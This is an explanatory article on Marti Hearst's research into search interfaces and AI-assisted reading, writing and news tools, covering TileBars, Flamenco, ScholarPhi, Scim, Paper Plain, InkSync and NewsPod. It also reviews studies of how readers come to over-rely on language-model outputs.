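# Marti Hearst's research on interfaces for AI-assisted reading, writing and information seeking

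## Hearst's background in search interfaces and stated views on AI

Marti Hearst is a computer scientist and professor in the School of Information at the University of California, Berkeley. She studies search interfaces, computational linguistics and human-computer interaction. With collaborators, many of them at the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, she has built and tested tools that help people read scientific papers, edit text and find information. Several of the newer tools use language models. Nearly all of this work is joint, and other researchers often led it.

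Hearst took all three of her computer science degrees at Berkeley and was on the research staff of Xerox PARC from 1994 to 1997, according to Edge's short profile, *Marti Hearst*. She is a past president of the Association for Computational Linguistics and a member of the CHI Academy, which recognizes work on human-computer interaction, according to *Marti Hearst*, a profile on the site of the machine-learning podcast TWIML. Linguists know her best for "Hearst patterns", published in 1992, which are phrases like "fruits such as apples" from which a program can learn that an apple is a kind of fruit. The later reading and writing tools draw more on her work on search.

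### TileBars

Until the early 1990s, most retrieval systems searched titles and abstracts, where nearly every uncommon word relates to the main topic. In a long article, one or two main topics run throughout while subtopics come and go, so a query word may appear on every page or in a single sentence, and a ranked list does not show which. Hearst (1995), in *TileBars*, gave the example of searching for "image" and "network" in a database of conference announcements using WAIS, an early internet search system. WAIS returned titles, scores and document lengths. A user who wanted a dense discussion of images and only a passing mention of networks could neither request such documents nor see which results fitted.

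TileBars replaced the bare score with a small picture of each document. A program called TextTiling first divides every document into passages of several paragraphs, putting a boundary where one group of words stops recurring together and another starts. The user enters a query as two or more sets of words, and the system retrieves documents with a minimum number of hits from every set. Each document's title appears next to a rectangle of squares, with one row for each word set and one column for each passage, so longer documents have longer rectangles. A square is white if no word from the set occurs in that passage, and black if there are eight or more occurrences. Two dark squares, one above the other, mark a passage that discusses both subjects. Clicking on either square opens the document at that passage, with the query words highlighted.

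Hearst tried the display on about 132,000 documents, mainly computer trade news, with one set of legal words and one set of words for networks. A document with dark squares in both rows described a network inside a law office. Another, with a dark network row and almost nothing in the legal row, was an advice column about configuring local networks. Its legal word came from a hypothetical question, but a system that ranked by word frequency alone would have placed it high. A third document, with a single isolated spot of overlap, looked less relevant than it was. It was a letter to the editor about the lack of liability law for computer networks.

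Hearst concluded from such cases that researchers worried too much about ranking. She cited a 1981 experiment by Noreault and colleagues, who paired 37 formulas for weighting query words with 64 formulas for combining the weights and found that the best pairs beat random order by only about 20%. This argument is weaker now that web search engines rank well, and Hearst herself later counted their accuracy among the reasons people stopped using hand-built web directories. Her complaint about opacity does not depend on this argument, because however good the ranking is, a person who sees only an ordered list cannot tell how the query words affected it.

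Hearst's 1995 evidence for TileBars was her own reading of sample results. She left user studies to future work, so she did not establish whether the tool helped anyone. In *Information Visualization for Text Analysis*, Hearst (2009) judged that text visualizations seem to work best for specialists who analyze data, and doubted that a searcher would want to see at a glance how query words are distributed across a whole set of results.

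### Faceted navigation and the Flamenco experiment

Flamenco, a project Hearst ran at Berkeley in the early 2000s, approached search through browsing. In *Integrating Navigation with Search*, a chapter of her textbook *Search User Interfaces*, Hearst (2009) explains the problem with Yahoo's old web directory. To find one particular kayaking company, a visitor had to follow the path Regional > U.S. States > California > Cities > Lotus > Business and Shopping > Paddling. A more obvious route through Recreation and Outdoors led to other kayaking sites but not that one. A single tree of categories has to mix places, subjects and types of business, and visitors cannot guess the order.

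Faceted navigation sorts items by several independent categories, called facets, instead of a single tree. Facets might include place, date and material, and each item can carry labels from all of them. In 1933, the librarian S. R. Ranganathan proposed describing items by multiple classes. Flamenco added a screen design that everyday users could work with, and tests of that design.

Hearst illustrates the design with a woodcut by the Japanese artist Inoue Yasuji, a night scene of a red shrine in snow. Its labels include medium (woodcut), place (Japan), colour (red) and objects (a lantern). A user of the art collection might pick Asia and then Japan, which leaves 538 works. The screen shows how many works have each remaining label. The user can then choose "Road" under built places, type "shrine" to search the remaining works, and find the woodcut. Clicking "lantern" then brings up every work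 with that label. The user can widen the search by deleting one facet or going back from Japan to Asia, while keeping the other choices.

The numbers keep people from running searches that return nothing. Older shopping sites asked customers to fill in every attribute at once, so a search for women's black shoes in size 4.5 and medium width, at a given price, could return nothing without showing which condition to drop. Flamenco's stated goals included avoiding empty results and giving users a feeling of control and understanding at all times.

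In 2003 Ka-Ping Yee, Kirsten Swearingen, Kevin Li and Hearst tested the design in a study that Hearst describes in the same chapter. Thirty-two art history students searched a museum collection of about 35,000 images with Flamenco and with a baseline that resembled Google's image search. They did four tasks on each interface, two structured and two open-ended. The team worded one structured task to match categories visible on the start page and the other to match no facet label.

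The students rated Flamenco significantly higher for being easy to use, easy to browse, flexible, interesting and enjoyable. The two interfaces did not differ significantly on "simple" and "overwhelming", which surprised Hearst because Flamenco puts far more on the screen. Overall, 91% preferred Flamenco, and 88% called it more useful for the searching they usually do, but about half preferred the baseline for finding pictures of roses, a task that needs only one category. Students preferred Flamenco overall even though it ran roughly ten times slower. Some students had described themselves at the outset as keyword searchers. They began by searching with keywords and moved to clicking on categories as they got used to the system.

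Apart from the observed shift away from keywords, these results are all participants' opinions. The participants had training in the subject, and the researchers designed the tasks to suit the collection and that training. The baseline also differed from Flamenco in many ways, so the comparison cannot show which feature led people to prefer Flamenco. Still, by 2009 Hearst called faceted navigation the de facto standard for information-rich sites, from online shops to library catalogues. She also notes that it works only if the labels are right and match the way users think about the material.

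### What different user studies can establish

The Flamenco experiment was a usability study, in which people tried a tool on set tasks while researchers recorded their performance and opinions. It used a within-subjects design, meaning that each participant used every version under comparison. Someone who rates generously does so for both versions, so differences between people matter less and a few dozen participants can be enough. The drawback is that using one version affects how participants judge the next. Students who had already seen the faceted interface rated the baseline considerably lower than students who used the baseline first. The team balanced the order, which stops this effect from favouring either version overall, but each rating is still relative to what the participant had used before.

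Hearst also criticizes the choice of tasks in a 2001 experiment in which Dumais and colleagues found that grouping search results by category saved people a lot of time. One task was to find the home page of the band They Might Be Giants using the supplied query "giants", which hardly anyone would use to search for the band. Hearst expected the time savings to shrink, and perhaps vanish, with realistic queries.

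People can also like a tool without doing better with it. The same chapter describes a 2008 study in which Kules and Shneiderman asked 24 journalism students to search the web for article ideas, with and without categories beside the results. The students found the version with categories more appealing and looked at more of the results, but the quality of their ideas did not differ significantly between the two versions.

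A diary study gives the researcher less control than a laboratory study. People use a tool in their own work over days or weeks and report on it, so the tasks are real, but the researcher usually has no answer key and often no second version of the tool for comparison. Usage logs are a related source of evidence. Over eight months, Cutrell and colleagues followed more than 200 people who used a system called Phlat to search their own files and email, and 47% of queries used some kind of filter. This shows that people found filters worth using, but not how often they found what they wanted.

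### From search to writing and reading

Hearst presented *Can Natural Language Processing Become Natural Language Coaching?* (Hearst, 2015) at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in Beijing in July 2015. She argued that education may be one of the best uses for advanced language technology, and singled out learning to write, mastery learning (in which students master each unit before moving on) and peer learning. The title contrasts a language processor, which takes in a text and returns a result such as a corrected sentence, with a coach, which would help people improve their own writing.

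A processor can be judged by its output, but a coach should be judged by what the writer can do afterwards, including without help. Language models have since made the processor approach very easy, because a program can now rewrite a whole draft on request. InkSync, a later editor that Hearst helped design, falls somewhere between the two because a language model proposes changes and the writer accepts or rejects each one.

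Hearst's work on reading has mainly been through the Semantic Reader project, where she is one of the leads. In this project, the Allen Institute for AI works with universities including Berkeley and the University of Washington to make scientific papers easier to read. Its prototypes are augmented reading interfaces, document viewers that add aids such as definitions, highlights or summaries to the original text. ScholarPhi, for instance, explains a paper's terms and symbols where they appear. The institute also offers a public paper-reading tool called Semantic Reader.

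### Positions on AI search and on alignment

Hearst has warned about search engines that write answers. In *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery, she said that generative AI can summarize vast amounts of information, but "it can also mirror the ...". The UC Berkeley School of Information (2025) publicized her warning on the social network Bluesky on 5 November 2025.

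The way people use such answers strengthens the warning. A conventional search engine lists links, and users compare the sources themselves. An answer engine combines material from several sources into one short text with citations. *Answer Engines Redefine Search*, a 2025 news article in Communications of the ACM, cites a Pew Research Center study in which 1% of Google users who met an AI summary clicked on a link inside it, and 26% ended their browsing session after reading a page with such a summary. Clicks are an imperfect sign of trust, since many questions are too trivial to check and people can check elsewhere. But if a summary misreported its source, almost none of these users would have found out from the source. This makes the TileBars complaint more serious, because users of a ranked list at least had to open a document before believing it.

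Hearst's other public position, which she shares with co-authors, concerns alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with people's goals and values. In *Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2025) proposed a discussion group at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, in the spring of 2025. The proposal has eleven authors, with Hearst listed last. They contend that most alignment research has centred on the AI system and treated alignment as static and one-way, and so has neglected how people and systems change as they interact. A workshop followed on 27 April at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and Hearst was one of its fifteen organizers. In the workshop's description, which has the same title, Shen, Ma and colleagues (2025) describe alignment as an ongoing, reciprocal process in which humans and AI systems both adapt. They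 wanted work on training methods that let systems respond to changes in the world, and on ways to evaluate such adjustments as they happen.

Neither text identifies a view as Hearst's own, and both set a research agenda without testing it. People clearly adapt to software, as the keyword searchers in the Flamenco experiment did within one session. Some readers adapt to a tool by learning where it tends to fail, but others stop checking its output. Not checking leads to overreliance, which means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong.

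Ratings like those from 2003 cannot distinguish between these two readers, since both may like the tool equally well. Evaluating the later reading and writing tools is harder because it requires finding out whether people understand, write or find things better with the tool than without it, whether they notice when its output is wrong, and whether they keep control over what they read and what goes out under their name.

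## Controlled experiments with readers of scientific papers

Controlled experiments with readers tested three tools from the Semantic Reader project. ScholarPhi explains the terms and symbols in a paper, Scim highlights passages for people who are skimming, and Paper Plain helps patients read medical research. Hearst co-authored the papers on all three tools, whose first authors are Andrew Head, Raymond Fok and Tal August. In *The Semantic Reader Project*, Lo, Chang and colleagues (2023) count the tools among ten prototypes that the project tested with more than 300 people, and conclude that the prototypes improved scholars' "reading experiences". With these three tools, readers located information faster or found reading easier, but there is little evidence that they understood more.

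### Looking up terms and symbols

A research paper can contain hundreds of terms and symbols that its authors coined for that paper alone. In *Augmenting Scientific Papers with Just-in-Time, Position-Sensitive Definitions of Terms and Symbols* (2020), Head, Lo and colleagues watched nine students read a scientific text of their choice for forty minutes while thinking aloud. Terms confused eight of them, and mathematical symbols confused four. Most guessed at the meaning or read on hoping for an explanation, because searching for one meant losing track of a difficult passage. One student wrote definitions of the key symbols in the margins.

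The team then tried four prototypes with 24 researchers over a year. When a prototype listed every meaning of a symbol, readers wanted to know which one applied to the passage they were reading. Pop-up boxes full of formulas and examples covered text that readers wanted to see. One reader, already struggling with the paper, did not have "much left over for the tool".

Head and colleagues use the example of a machine-learning paper about clustering, in which the symbol *k* first refers to a component of a statistical mixture and later sets the number of clusters that an algorithm should produce. In the final design of ScholarPhi, a reader who clicks on *k* in an equation sees a small box under it (a tooltip) with a position-sensitive definition, which is the most recent definition before that point in the paper. A link in the tooltip leads to the sentence that the definition came from, and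 buttons open lists of all the definitions, formulas and uses of *k*.

The reader may want to know more about *k*, such as how many components the authors recommend. The "declutter" filter fades every sentence that does not contain *k*, so the reader can scroll through the ones that do. If the rest of the equation is also unfamiliar, the reader can click on the equation to see a diagram that labels every defined symbol. A symbol with a subscript gets one label for the whole and others for its parts. A glossary at the front of the paper also lists key terms and symbols in order of appearance.

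Head and colleagues compared ScholarPhi with an ordinary PDF reader and with a version that had only the declutter filter. Twenty-seven people took part by video call, 18 of them doctoral students. All used the same well-known paper on natural language processing. Each person answered three questions, one with each interface, and had four minutes per question. Participants had to identify the best model in a table of results, the text collections that made up a dataset, and every meaning of the capital letter *T*.

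With ScholarPhi, participants answered about 45 seconds faster on average than with the PDF reader and viewed 25 percentage points less of the paper. On five-point scales, they rated finding the answer 1.7 points easier and their confidence in it 0.8 points higher, but their answers were correct no more often. Declutter alone reduced the share of the paper viewed by 14 percentage points but did not save a significant amount of time.

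Accuracy stayed level because of the question about *T*. Participants did better with ScholarPhi on the other two questions, but almost everyone who used it for this one got it wrong. The paper uses *T* inconsistently and does not define all of its meanings, so ScholarPhi's list of definitions was incomplete, but participants assumed it was complete. Only nine people used ScholarPhi for this question, but their results are the clearest case of overreliance in the three experiments. The overreliance came from missing definitions rather than a false one.

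The team extracted the definitions shown on the screen by hand so that it could test the design separately from the algorithms. Software found the symbols, formulas and uses, and the team corrected a few of its mistakes. The experiment therefore shows what the interface can do with very good definitions. The team also tried an automatic detector on the same paper, but it found only 6% of the definitions of terms and symbols, so a fully automatic ScholarPhi would have left far more gaps of the kind that misled people about *T*.

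Participants then read the paper freely for 15 to 20 minutes, and all but one used at least one feature. The median reader opened ten symbol tooltips, five term tooltips and three equation diagrams. Twenty-four of the 27 expected to use symbol tooltips "often" or "always" if their own software had them. Only six spent ten seconds or more on the glossary, and some preferred ordinary text search over the declutter feature.

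### Finding passages while skimming

ScholarPhi helps readers who already know which word is giving them trouble, but skimmers must first decide where to look. *Scim* (Fok, Kambhamettu and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool that highlights sentences in four colours, one for each facet of the paper: objectives, novelty, methods and results. Scim sorts the sentences within a document by facet, as Flamenco did with whole items.

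A small language model called MiniLM, released in 2020, assigns the facets. The team first trained it on abstracts that people had labelled sentence by sentence, but it then did not work well enough on the body of a paper. Labelling full papers by hand was slow and expensive, so the team instead wrote rough rules, such as that a sentence containing "novel" or "propose" probably describes something new. They applied these rules to about 606,000 sentences from 3,051 papers on language processing. A program called Snorkel resolved conflicts between the rules, and the team trained the model on the resulting labels.

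To check the result, the team asked three paid annotators to mark the significant sentences in each of 20 papers. The team scored the model with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both wrong picks and missed sentences. The model scored 0.53 against the annotators' majority choices. The annotators also disagreed a good deal among themselves, scoring 0.73 against one another.

Scim adjusts the model's choices before displaying them. Readers of an early prototype became uneasy when they saw long stretches without highlights, so Scim gives priority to sentences in paragraphs that have none yet, and most paragraphs end up with at least one. A highlight may therefore mark only the best sentence in an unimportant paragraph, and Fok and colleagues acknowledge that an even spread cannot always follow importance.

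Readers can use a slider for each facet to change the number of highlights across the paper, or switch the facet off. Plus and minus buttons beside a paragraph add or remove highlights there. Coloured marks in the scroll bar show where each kind of content appears, and a side panel lists all the highlighted sentences, each with a link to its place in the text.

Nineteen people, mostly graduate students and all experienced in reading papers on language processing, compared Scim with a standard document reader. They skimmed papers from a 2022 conference and answered multiple-choice questions, retrying each one until they got it right. The team included questions with answers both inside and outside the highlighted text.

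| Where the answer lay | Mean time with Scim | Mean time with standard reader | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| In highlighted text | 93.8 s | 127.3 s | Yes |
| Outside the highlights | 94.8 s | 108.0 s | No |
| All questions | 94.3 s | 117.7 s | Yes |

Participants' first answers were right 80% of the time with Scim and 76% with the standard reader, which is not a significant difference. They found the questions equally difficult with both.

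Fok and colleagues had worried that highlights would slow people down when the answer was outside them, but the times showed no sign of this. The more serious risk is that readers miss an important sentence that Scim left unmarked. The procedure protected participants from this because they knew that an answer existed, and a wrong choice sent them back to the paper. Someone skimming without a question in mind has nothing to alert them to what they missed.

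The task also differed somewhat from ordinary skimming. Some participants searched for keywords from the question, and Fok and colleagues concede that these participants' results may reflect scanning for a particular fact more than getting a general idea of a paper. They ran a separate two-week diary study to examine ordinary skimming. They also warn that tools like Scim could tempt researchers to skim papers they should read carefully, a risk that a one-hour session cannot test.

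### Reading medical papers without medical training

ScholarPhi and Scim are for researchers, who know roughly how a paper works. *Paper Plain* (August, Wang and colleagues, 2022) is for patients and carers, who sometimes turn to research papers when leaflets and websites do not cover their condition. The team first watched 12 people without medical or research experience read papers about lupus or a herniated disc, imagining that they or someone close to them had the diagnosis. As expected, vocabulary was an obstacle. One reader did not know that "in vitro" meant the drugs had not been tested in people, and discovered this only after reading most of the article.

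Eleven of the 12 also had trouble knowing what to read. They started at the top and worked through statistical results they later had no use for, and one spent the full 40 minutes on a single paper.

Paper Plain has four features. Clicking on a medical term brings up a definition from Wiktionary or a medical vocabulary database. ScholarPhi takes its definitions from the paper itself, but in a medical paper that text would be as hard to follow as the term. A flag beside each section heading opens a "gist", a short summary in plain language. A side panel lists eight key questions, such as what the paper found and what its limitations are. Clicking on a question takes the reader to a paragraph that answers it, with a gist of the answer beside it.

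GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, wrote the gists. The team prompted it to rephrase a passage for a fifth grader, since aiming at second grade made the output too vague. GPT-3 tended to copy the text when it received a whole section, so the team gave it only the first sentence of each paragraph. A section gist could therefore miss anything later in a paragraph. A separate program, trained to answer biomedical questions, found the passages for the key questions.

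GPT-3 made mistakes, such as calling peptides (short chains of amino acids) a surgery. When the team saw an error, a repetition or copied text, they generated the gist again, up to five times, and chose the most fluent or correct version by hand. To keep readers close to the original, they made gists appear only on request and next to the passage, because people who tried the early prototypes had compared the gists with the original text.

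Hand selection did not remove every problem from the answer gists. August and colleagues illustrate the gists with a passage about two peptides for lupus. One had reached late-stage trials despite controversial results. The other had failed to meet the main goal of a mid-stage trial, and its development had stopped. The gist describes a single drug that is not yet approved but "seems to help" people with lupus. The passage does mention a possible benefit for some patients, but the gist merges the two drugs into one and leaves out the failed trial, which may be the most important fact for a patient looking for treatments. This is a lapse in factual consistency, which requires the source to support everything in a generated text.

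In the main experiment, 24 freelancers from the hiring site Upwork imagined having lupus or a herniated disc. Each person read one paper about each condition, with ten minutes per paper. The interface had four versions: one with all the features, one with only the key questions and their answer gists, one with only the section gists and definitions, and a plain PDF reader. Each person used two versions, so 12 people used each one.

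Participants found reading much easier with the full tool, rating the difficulty at a median of 2 out of 5, compared with 4 with the PDF reader. Their median confidence that they had understood the paper rose from 2 to 3.5, and their confidence that they had found all the relevant information rose from 2.5 to 4. Most of the benefit seems to have come from the key questions and answer gists. The version with only those features did not differ significantly from the full tool, while the version with only section gists and definitions did not make reading significantly easier than the PDF reader did. Of the 20 people who had the key questions in at least one session, 18 named them the most helpful feature.

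Readers scored only slightly higher on comprehension with Paper Plain, answering 3.67 of seven multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 3.50 with the PDF reader. Guessing would have produced 1.75. August and colleagues had not expected a large gain, so they used a non-inferiority test, which checks that a new tool is not worse than the old one by more than a set margin. Paper Plain passed, which is evidence that it does not seriously harm comprehension, but not that it helps.

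### Felt ease and measured comprehension

One participant read only the answer gists for one of the papers and gave the best possible ratings for ease and understanding, but answered only two of seven questions correctly. Most others also looked at the original text. One of them checked every gist against its section and found omissions, including the percentage of people who recovered from a surgery, but no false statements. Because the team had already removed the worst gists, the experiment could not measure how many readers would have caught a false one.

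The test's design partly explains the flat scores. August and colleagues wrote the questions so that the gists and highlighted answers would not give them away. The test was therefore a good check on whether the tool distracted people from the rest of the paper, but not on whether it helped them understand the highlighted passages. However, two practising physicians had helped choose the questions for their clinical importance, so readers felt surer of having all the relevant information without knowing more of what the physicians thought they should know. August and colleagues advise caution about the self-ratings because non-experts can be overconfident about scientific material.

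The Paper Plain experiment included a test of general understanding, whereas ScholarPhi's questions required readers to look things up and Scim's mostly measured how quickly they found an answer. None of the three experiments tested what readers remembered later. ScholarPhi's used only one paper, Paper Plain's two and Scim's a handful, all from computer science or medicine.

Small samples matter most where the researchers found no difference. In the ScholarPhi experiment, each version received only 27 answers, one per person. Accuracy was 15 percentage points higher with the declutter version than with ScholarPhi, a gap of about four answers, but the difference was not significant. The experiment could easily have missed a real gain or loss of that size. Participants may also have rated the new versions generously, because they could tell which version was new and, in the ScholarPhi and Paper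 Plain sessions, a researcher was watching. It is harder to explain the time savings this way.

Later experiments with newer models suggest that plain language can improve comprehension. Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, randomly assigned 4,563 people to read either original texts or versions simplified by a language model with the aim of losing as little content as possible. Accuracy on comprehension questions was about 4 percentage points higher with the simplified texts, and 14.6 points higher for biomedical articles. Readers also rated the simplified texts a third of a point easier on a five-point scale. These readers received a simplified version of the text itself, whereas Paper Plain's readers had the original with short gists beside it, so the gain does not carry over directly to Paper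 Plain's design. But the gain makes it less likely that Paper Plain's result reflects a general limit of simplification.

In *ReLay* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026), 50 people without medical training read three expert-written summaries of medical studies. For three other studies, the same people asked a chatbot running GPT-5.2, a model from 2025, questions and then read a summary the model had tailored to those questions. They understood the tailored summaries better and rated them higher. But the expert summaries always came first, and questioning the chatbot gave people extra time with the material, so the tailoring may not fully explain these results. Chan and colleagues also found that tailoring can introduce false statements and reinforce readers' existing biases. They chose expert summaries as the comparison partly because a 2025 study by Guo and colleagues had found that people understood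 human-written summaries better than those by language models, even though they gave both similar ratings.

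## Experiments with people who write or ask questions with AI help

ScholarPhi, Scim and Paper Plain kept the original paper on the screen, so a reader who doubted a definition or summary could check the source. People who ask a language model to revise an email or answer a question often have no source in front of them. Hearst helped design an editor, a news chatbot and an automatic podcast for these people. Philippe Laban, first at Berkeley and later at the software company Salesforce, led all three projects. Experiments with the editor, and independent experiments with AI search, suggest that well-designed warnings help people catch more errors, but many errors still get through.

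### Editing with InkSync

When someone asks a chatbot to improve a draft, it usually returns a complete new version. The writer has to compare the two texts to find the changes, then copy the good ones over by hand or accept the whole new version. In *Beyond the Chat*, Laban, Vig and colleagues (2023) surveyed 64 professionals in the United States, 80% of whom used chatbots for editing. Most merged the suggestions into their drafts by hand, but 17% said they copied the new version verbatim.

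In InkSync, the editor the team built, the model returns a list of small edits instead of a new draft. Each edit contains an exact string from the draft, a replacement for it, and a flag for whether the replacement adds new information. The editor finds the string, underlines it and shows the deleted and inserted words in colour. The writer accepts or dismisses the change with a click. If the writer has rewritten that passage, the string no longer matches and the suggestion lapses.

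Writers can request edits in a chat box, attach a comment to a selected passage, or ask for several rewordings of it. "Markers" run in the background, each checking for one kind of problem, such as typos or informal phrases.

This makes every change visible, but the writer still has to decide whether a new fact is true. When the team used GPT-4, the model behind InkSync in the experiments, to look for factual errors in finished emails, only about one in five of the errors it reported was real. InkSync therefore has GPT-4 flag edits that add information not already in the document, which is an easier judgment. GPT-4's flags matched the team's hand labels on 97.5% of 200 edits.

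One email from the first experiment, which had no warnings, recommended Iguazu Falls as a place "to swim and take photos". Swimming there is prohibited for safety reasons. If the model had suggested this phrase in the full version of InkSync, the writer would have seen a warning that the edit contained unverified information. Clicking "Verify" would have produced a few search queries that open in Google, and a writer who looked up swimming at the falls would probably have dismissed the edit.

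A writer in a hurry might have accepted it anyway. InkSync tracks every character that comes from the model, so the phrase would still appear in yellow when someone opened the document in the audit view. The auditor, who may be a colleague, can run the same searches and mark the phrase as verified, incorrect or not sure. The error stays in the document if the auditor also finds swimming plausible and doesn't check it. InkSync traces only the model's text, so it would have shown no warning or highlight if the writer had typed the sentence unaided.

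The first experiment tested only the editing features. The team analyzed data from 52 people, who each used three of six interfaces, spending about six minutes on each one. Participants had to turn a sloppy template from a fictional travel agency into a formal email with recommendations suited to the customer, such as a retired person with limited mobility.

| Interface | Language errors left per email | Tailored recommendations per email | Major factual errors found |
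|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 12.9 | 2.9 | 3 in 34 emails |
| Ordinary chat | 12.8 | 4.3 | 5 in 29 emails |
| Markers only | 7.0 | 1.5 | 1 in 32 emails |
| Comments and rewordings | 12.0 | 5.1 | 5 in 32 emails |
| InkSync chat | 11.6 | 5.5 | 5 in 30 emails |
| All four features | 5.2 | 4.9 | 3 in 35 emails |

Markers roughly halved the language errors, and the conversational features led to more recommendations. But the fairest test of InkSync's main idea, the clickable edit, is to compare InkSync's chat with ordinary chat, and the two did not differ significantly on either measure.

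The clearer benefit was reduced effort. People with ordinary chat changed their drafts more slowly than people with no AI help, while those with clickable edits were faster than both. The team measured speed by the number of characters changed, which does not show whether the changes were good. Participants also rated InkSync's chat higher than ordinary chat for how easily they could integrate its suggestions (4.3 versus 3.2 out of 5).

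Clickable edits did not keep false details out of the emails. About 15% of the emails written with a conversational feature contained a major factual error, compared with 6% of the others. Major errors were about equally common with the two kinds of chat, but minor errors were more common with InkSync's (15 in 30 emails, against 6 in 29). The counts are small, and probably too low, because the team reviewed only the errors that GPT-4 had reported. Still, there is no sign in them that approving each change separately makes people more sceptical. The conversational features also made the emails more alike, with fewer unique recommendations.

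The second experiment, with 35 people, tested the warnings and the audit. The team instructed GPT-4 to add subtle false details to about half of its suggestions so there would be errors to catch. The trips were to Madagascar, Jordan and Malaysia, which the team expected participants to know little about. Each person edited one email without warnings and another with warnings and suggested searches, then audited an email from one of these sessions.

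Writers kept out 43.5% of the false edits when they saw warnings and 23.4% when they didn't. The paper's introduction describes this as a 44% reduction in accepted errors, but the average number accepted fell only from 2.3 to 1.7 per email, or by about a quarter. When an auditor also checked an email written with warnings, the writer and auditor together rejected or flagged 73% of the false edits.

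Lack of time partly explains this. Writers checked about two of the roughly six edits the model suggested per session. A check took 44 seconds on average, so checking every edit would have taken more than four of the five minutes allowed.

The experiment may also overstate what warnings would do in ordinary use. InkSync's warning appears on every new fact, true or false. About half the suggestions in the experiment were false, so the warnings were often justified, but a writer who has checked dozens of true statements may stop checking. Laban and colleagues list the session without warnings first and do not mention varying the order, so practice or growing suspicion could account for part of the improvement.

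### Questions that lead people through the news

In *What's The Latest?*, Laban, Canny and Hearst (2021) built a news chatbot that suggests questions, since someone new to a story may not know what to ask. It groups articles from about 20 international news sources into stories and gives each story its own chatroom. The language model GPT-2 generates possible questions for every paragraph, and a second model identifies which paragraphs answer which questions.

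The chatbot uses these links to avoid repeating itself. In a story about bushfires in Australia, paragraphs from two newspapers may report when the fires started, how many people died and how much land burned. Once the reader has seen one of these paragraphs, the system marks all three questions as answered and skips the other because it answers no new questions. It then offers three unanswered questions, favouring those that many unread paragraphs answer. It replies with passages from the original articles and shows their source.

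Fifty-six crowd workers used the chatbot for eight minutes. Conversations averaged 24.9 messages per chatroom for the 18 people who saw suggested questions chosen by this method, 15.3 for the 16 who saw randomly chosen ones and 8.1 for the 22 who saw none. Most of the difference came from clicks on suggested questions, and people in all three groups typed only one or two questions of their own.

People who saw the chosen questions found the chatbot more satisfying than people who saw none, and they rated its answers more informative (5.1 out of 7, compared with 3.6). But conversations with chosen questions were not significantly longer than those with random ones, so the results are better evidence for suggesting questions than for this way of choosing them. A longer conversation also doesn't show that anyone learned more, and the team did not test for learning.

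*NewsPod* (Laban, Ye and colleagues, 2022) turns the same kind of network into an automatic podcast. After a headline and summary, one synthetic voice asks questions and another reads paragraphs that answer them. The program starts with the question that the most paragraphs answer. From those paragraphs, it picks the one that answers the most questions. It then drops every question that paragraph answers and repeats the process until the segment is long enough. A segment on Switzerland's vote to ban face coverings begins with "What would the ban mean?" and goes on to the size of the country's Muslim population.

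In the first experiment, 61 people each heard one of four versions. Of the 15 who heard the automatic questions and answers, 12 (80%) said they would use the system for news, compared with 10 of the 16 (63%) who heard an article read aloud in one voice. Average ratings for interest and coherence were almost the same for both versions, so the abstract's claim that participants preferred NewsPod to the baseline has little support. A question-and-answer script written by one of the researchers, who had a background in journalism, scored significantly higher than every other version on both ratings. Randomly selected questions did worst.

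The second experiment, with 40 people, tested whether listeners would ask questions themselves. When the podcast paused after each segment and invited questions, 85% asked at least one, compared with 55% when it did not pause. Again, most of the increase came from clicks on suggested questions. Listeners rated 79% of the answers to suggested questions as good, but found 76% of the answers to questions they typed irrelevant or confusing.

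The answering model could only extract a passage from the articles, while many listeners wanted background or a synthesis of several reports. Newer language models can provide both, so the 76% figure is weak evidence about current systems. Suggested questions had an advantage regardless of the model's age, because the program had already found a paragraph to answer each one, but they steer people toward what the coverage answers. NewsPod also read out the paragraph each answer came from, which let listeners identify the source of an unhelpful answer but did not make the answer more helpful.

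### Overreliance in AI search

*Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) measured whether people believed false answers, which the news experiments did not. Its 90 participants chose between pairs of SUVs for a delivery business. The better vehicle was the one with more cargo space for its length. One group used a conventional search engine, and the other used a tool built on GPT-3.5 that answered in prose without citing sources. People with the AI tool took an average of 1.6 minutes per choice, while those with the search engine took 3.4 minutes. On the first four choices, the two groups were about equally accurate.

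For the fifth, the researchers picked a Toyota for which GPT-3.5 tended to give the cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down. Of the participants who used the search engine, 93% chose correctly, compared with only 47% of those who used the AI tool. Both groups rated their results as equally reliable.

How people asked made a large difference. Of the 51 people with the AI tool, 30 asked a single question, and 23 of those 30 received a wrong answer and acted on it. Most of the 23 had pasted the whole task into the box. All 11 people who split the problem into four or more queries received correct figures and chose correctly. Nobody who got a wrong answer went back to check a particular figure.

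In a second experiment, with 120 people, Spatharioti and colleagues coloured a number red if the model had given it a probability of 50% or less. One group saw only the red colouring, another also saw more probable numbers in green, and a third saw no colours. On the difficult choice, 26% were right without colours, 53% with red only and 58% with both. The colours helped mainly by prompting people to ask again.

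A red number is more informative than InkSync's warning because it singles out facts that are more likely to be wrong. The colour works only if the model's probabilities reflect the truth, which they often do not. The researchers also made sure that asking again would help by giving the model correct figures for everything except the first query of the difficult task. Even so, more than 40% of the people who saw colours chose the wrong vehicle.

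### Whether people check the sources

Some participants complained that the AI search tool gave no sources. Citations would have let them check its answers, but citations can also make checking seem unnecessary. According to the blog essay *Just Checking* (2025), Li and Aral (2025) found that people trust AI-generated text more when it has citations, even if the citations are wrong or invented.

Some researchers use chatbots they do not trust, even though their work depends on accurate sources. In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) watched 16 academic researchers use chatbots of their choice for tasks from their own work. The participants did not know beforehand that the study was about checking. Nine said they did not trust language models but used them anyway because they were useful. Similarly, CJR's *AI Versus Accuracy?* (2026) reports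 that people who get news from chatbots seem to prefer them to opening individual stories, although they know the answers can be inaccurate.

The researchers often had reasons for not checking. Six put off checking until they needed the information for a paper or other piece of work. One noticed that a summary named the wrong version of GPT-4 but ignored the mistake because it did not affect the task, which is different from overreliance. Another checked one quotation, found its two halves in separate sentences of the paper, and then accepted the next two without checking them.

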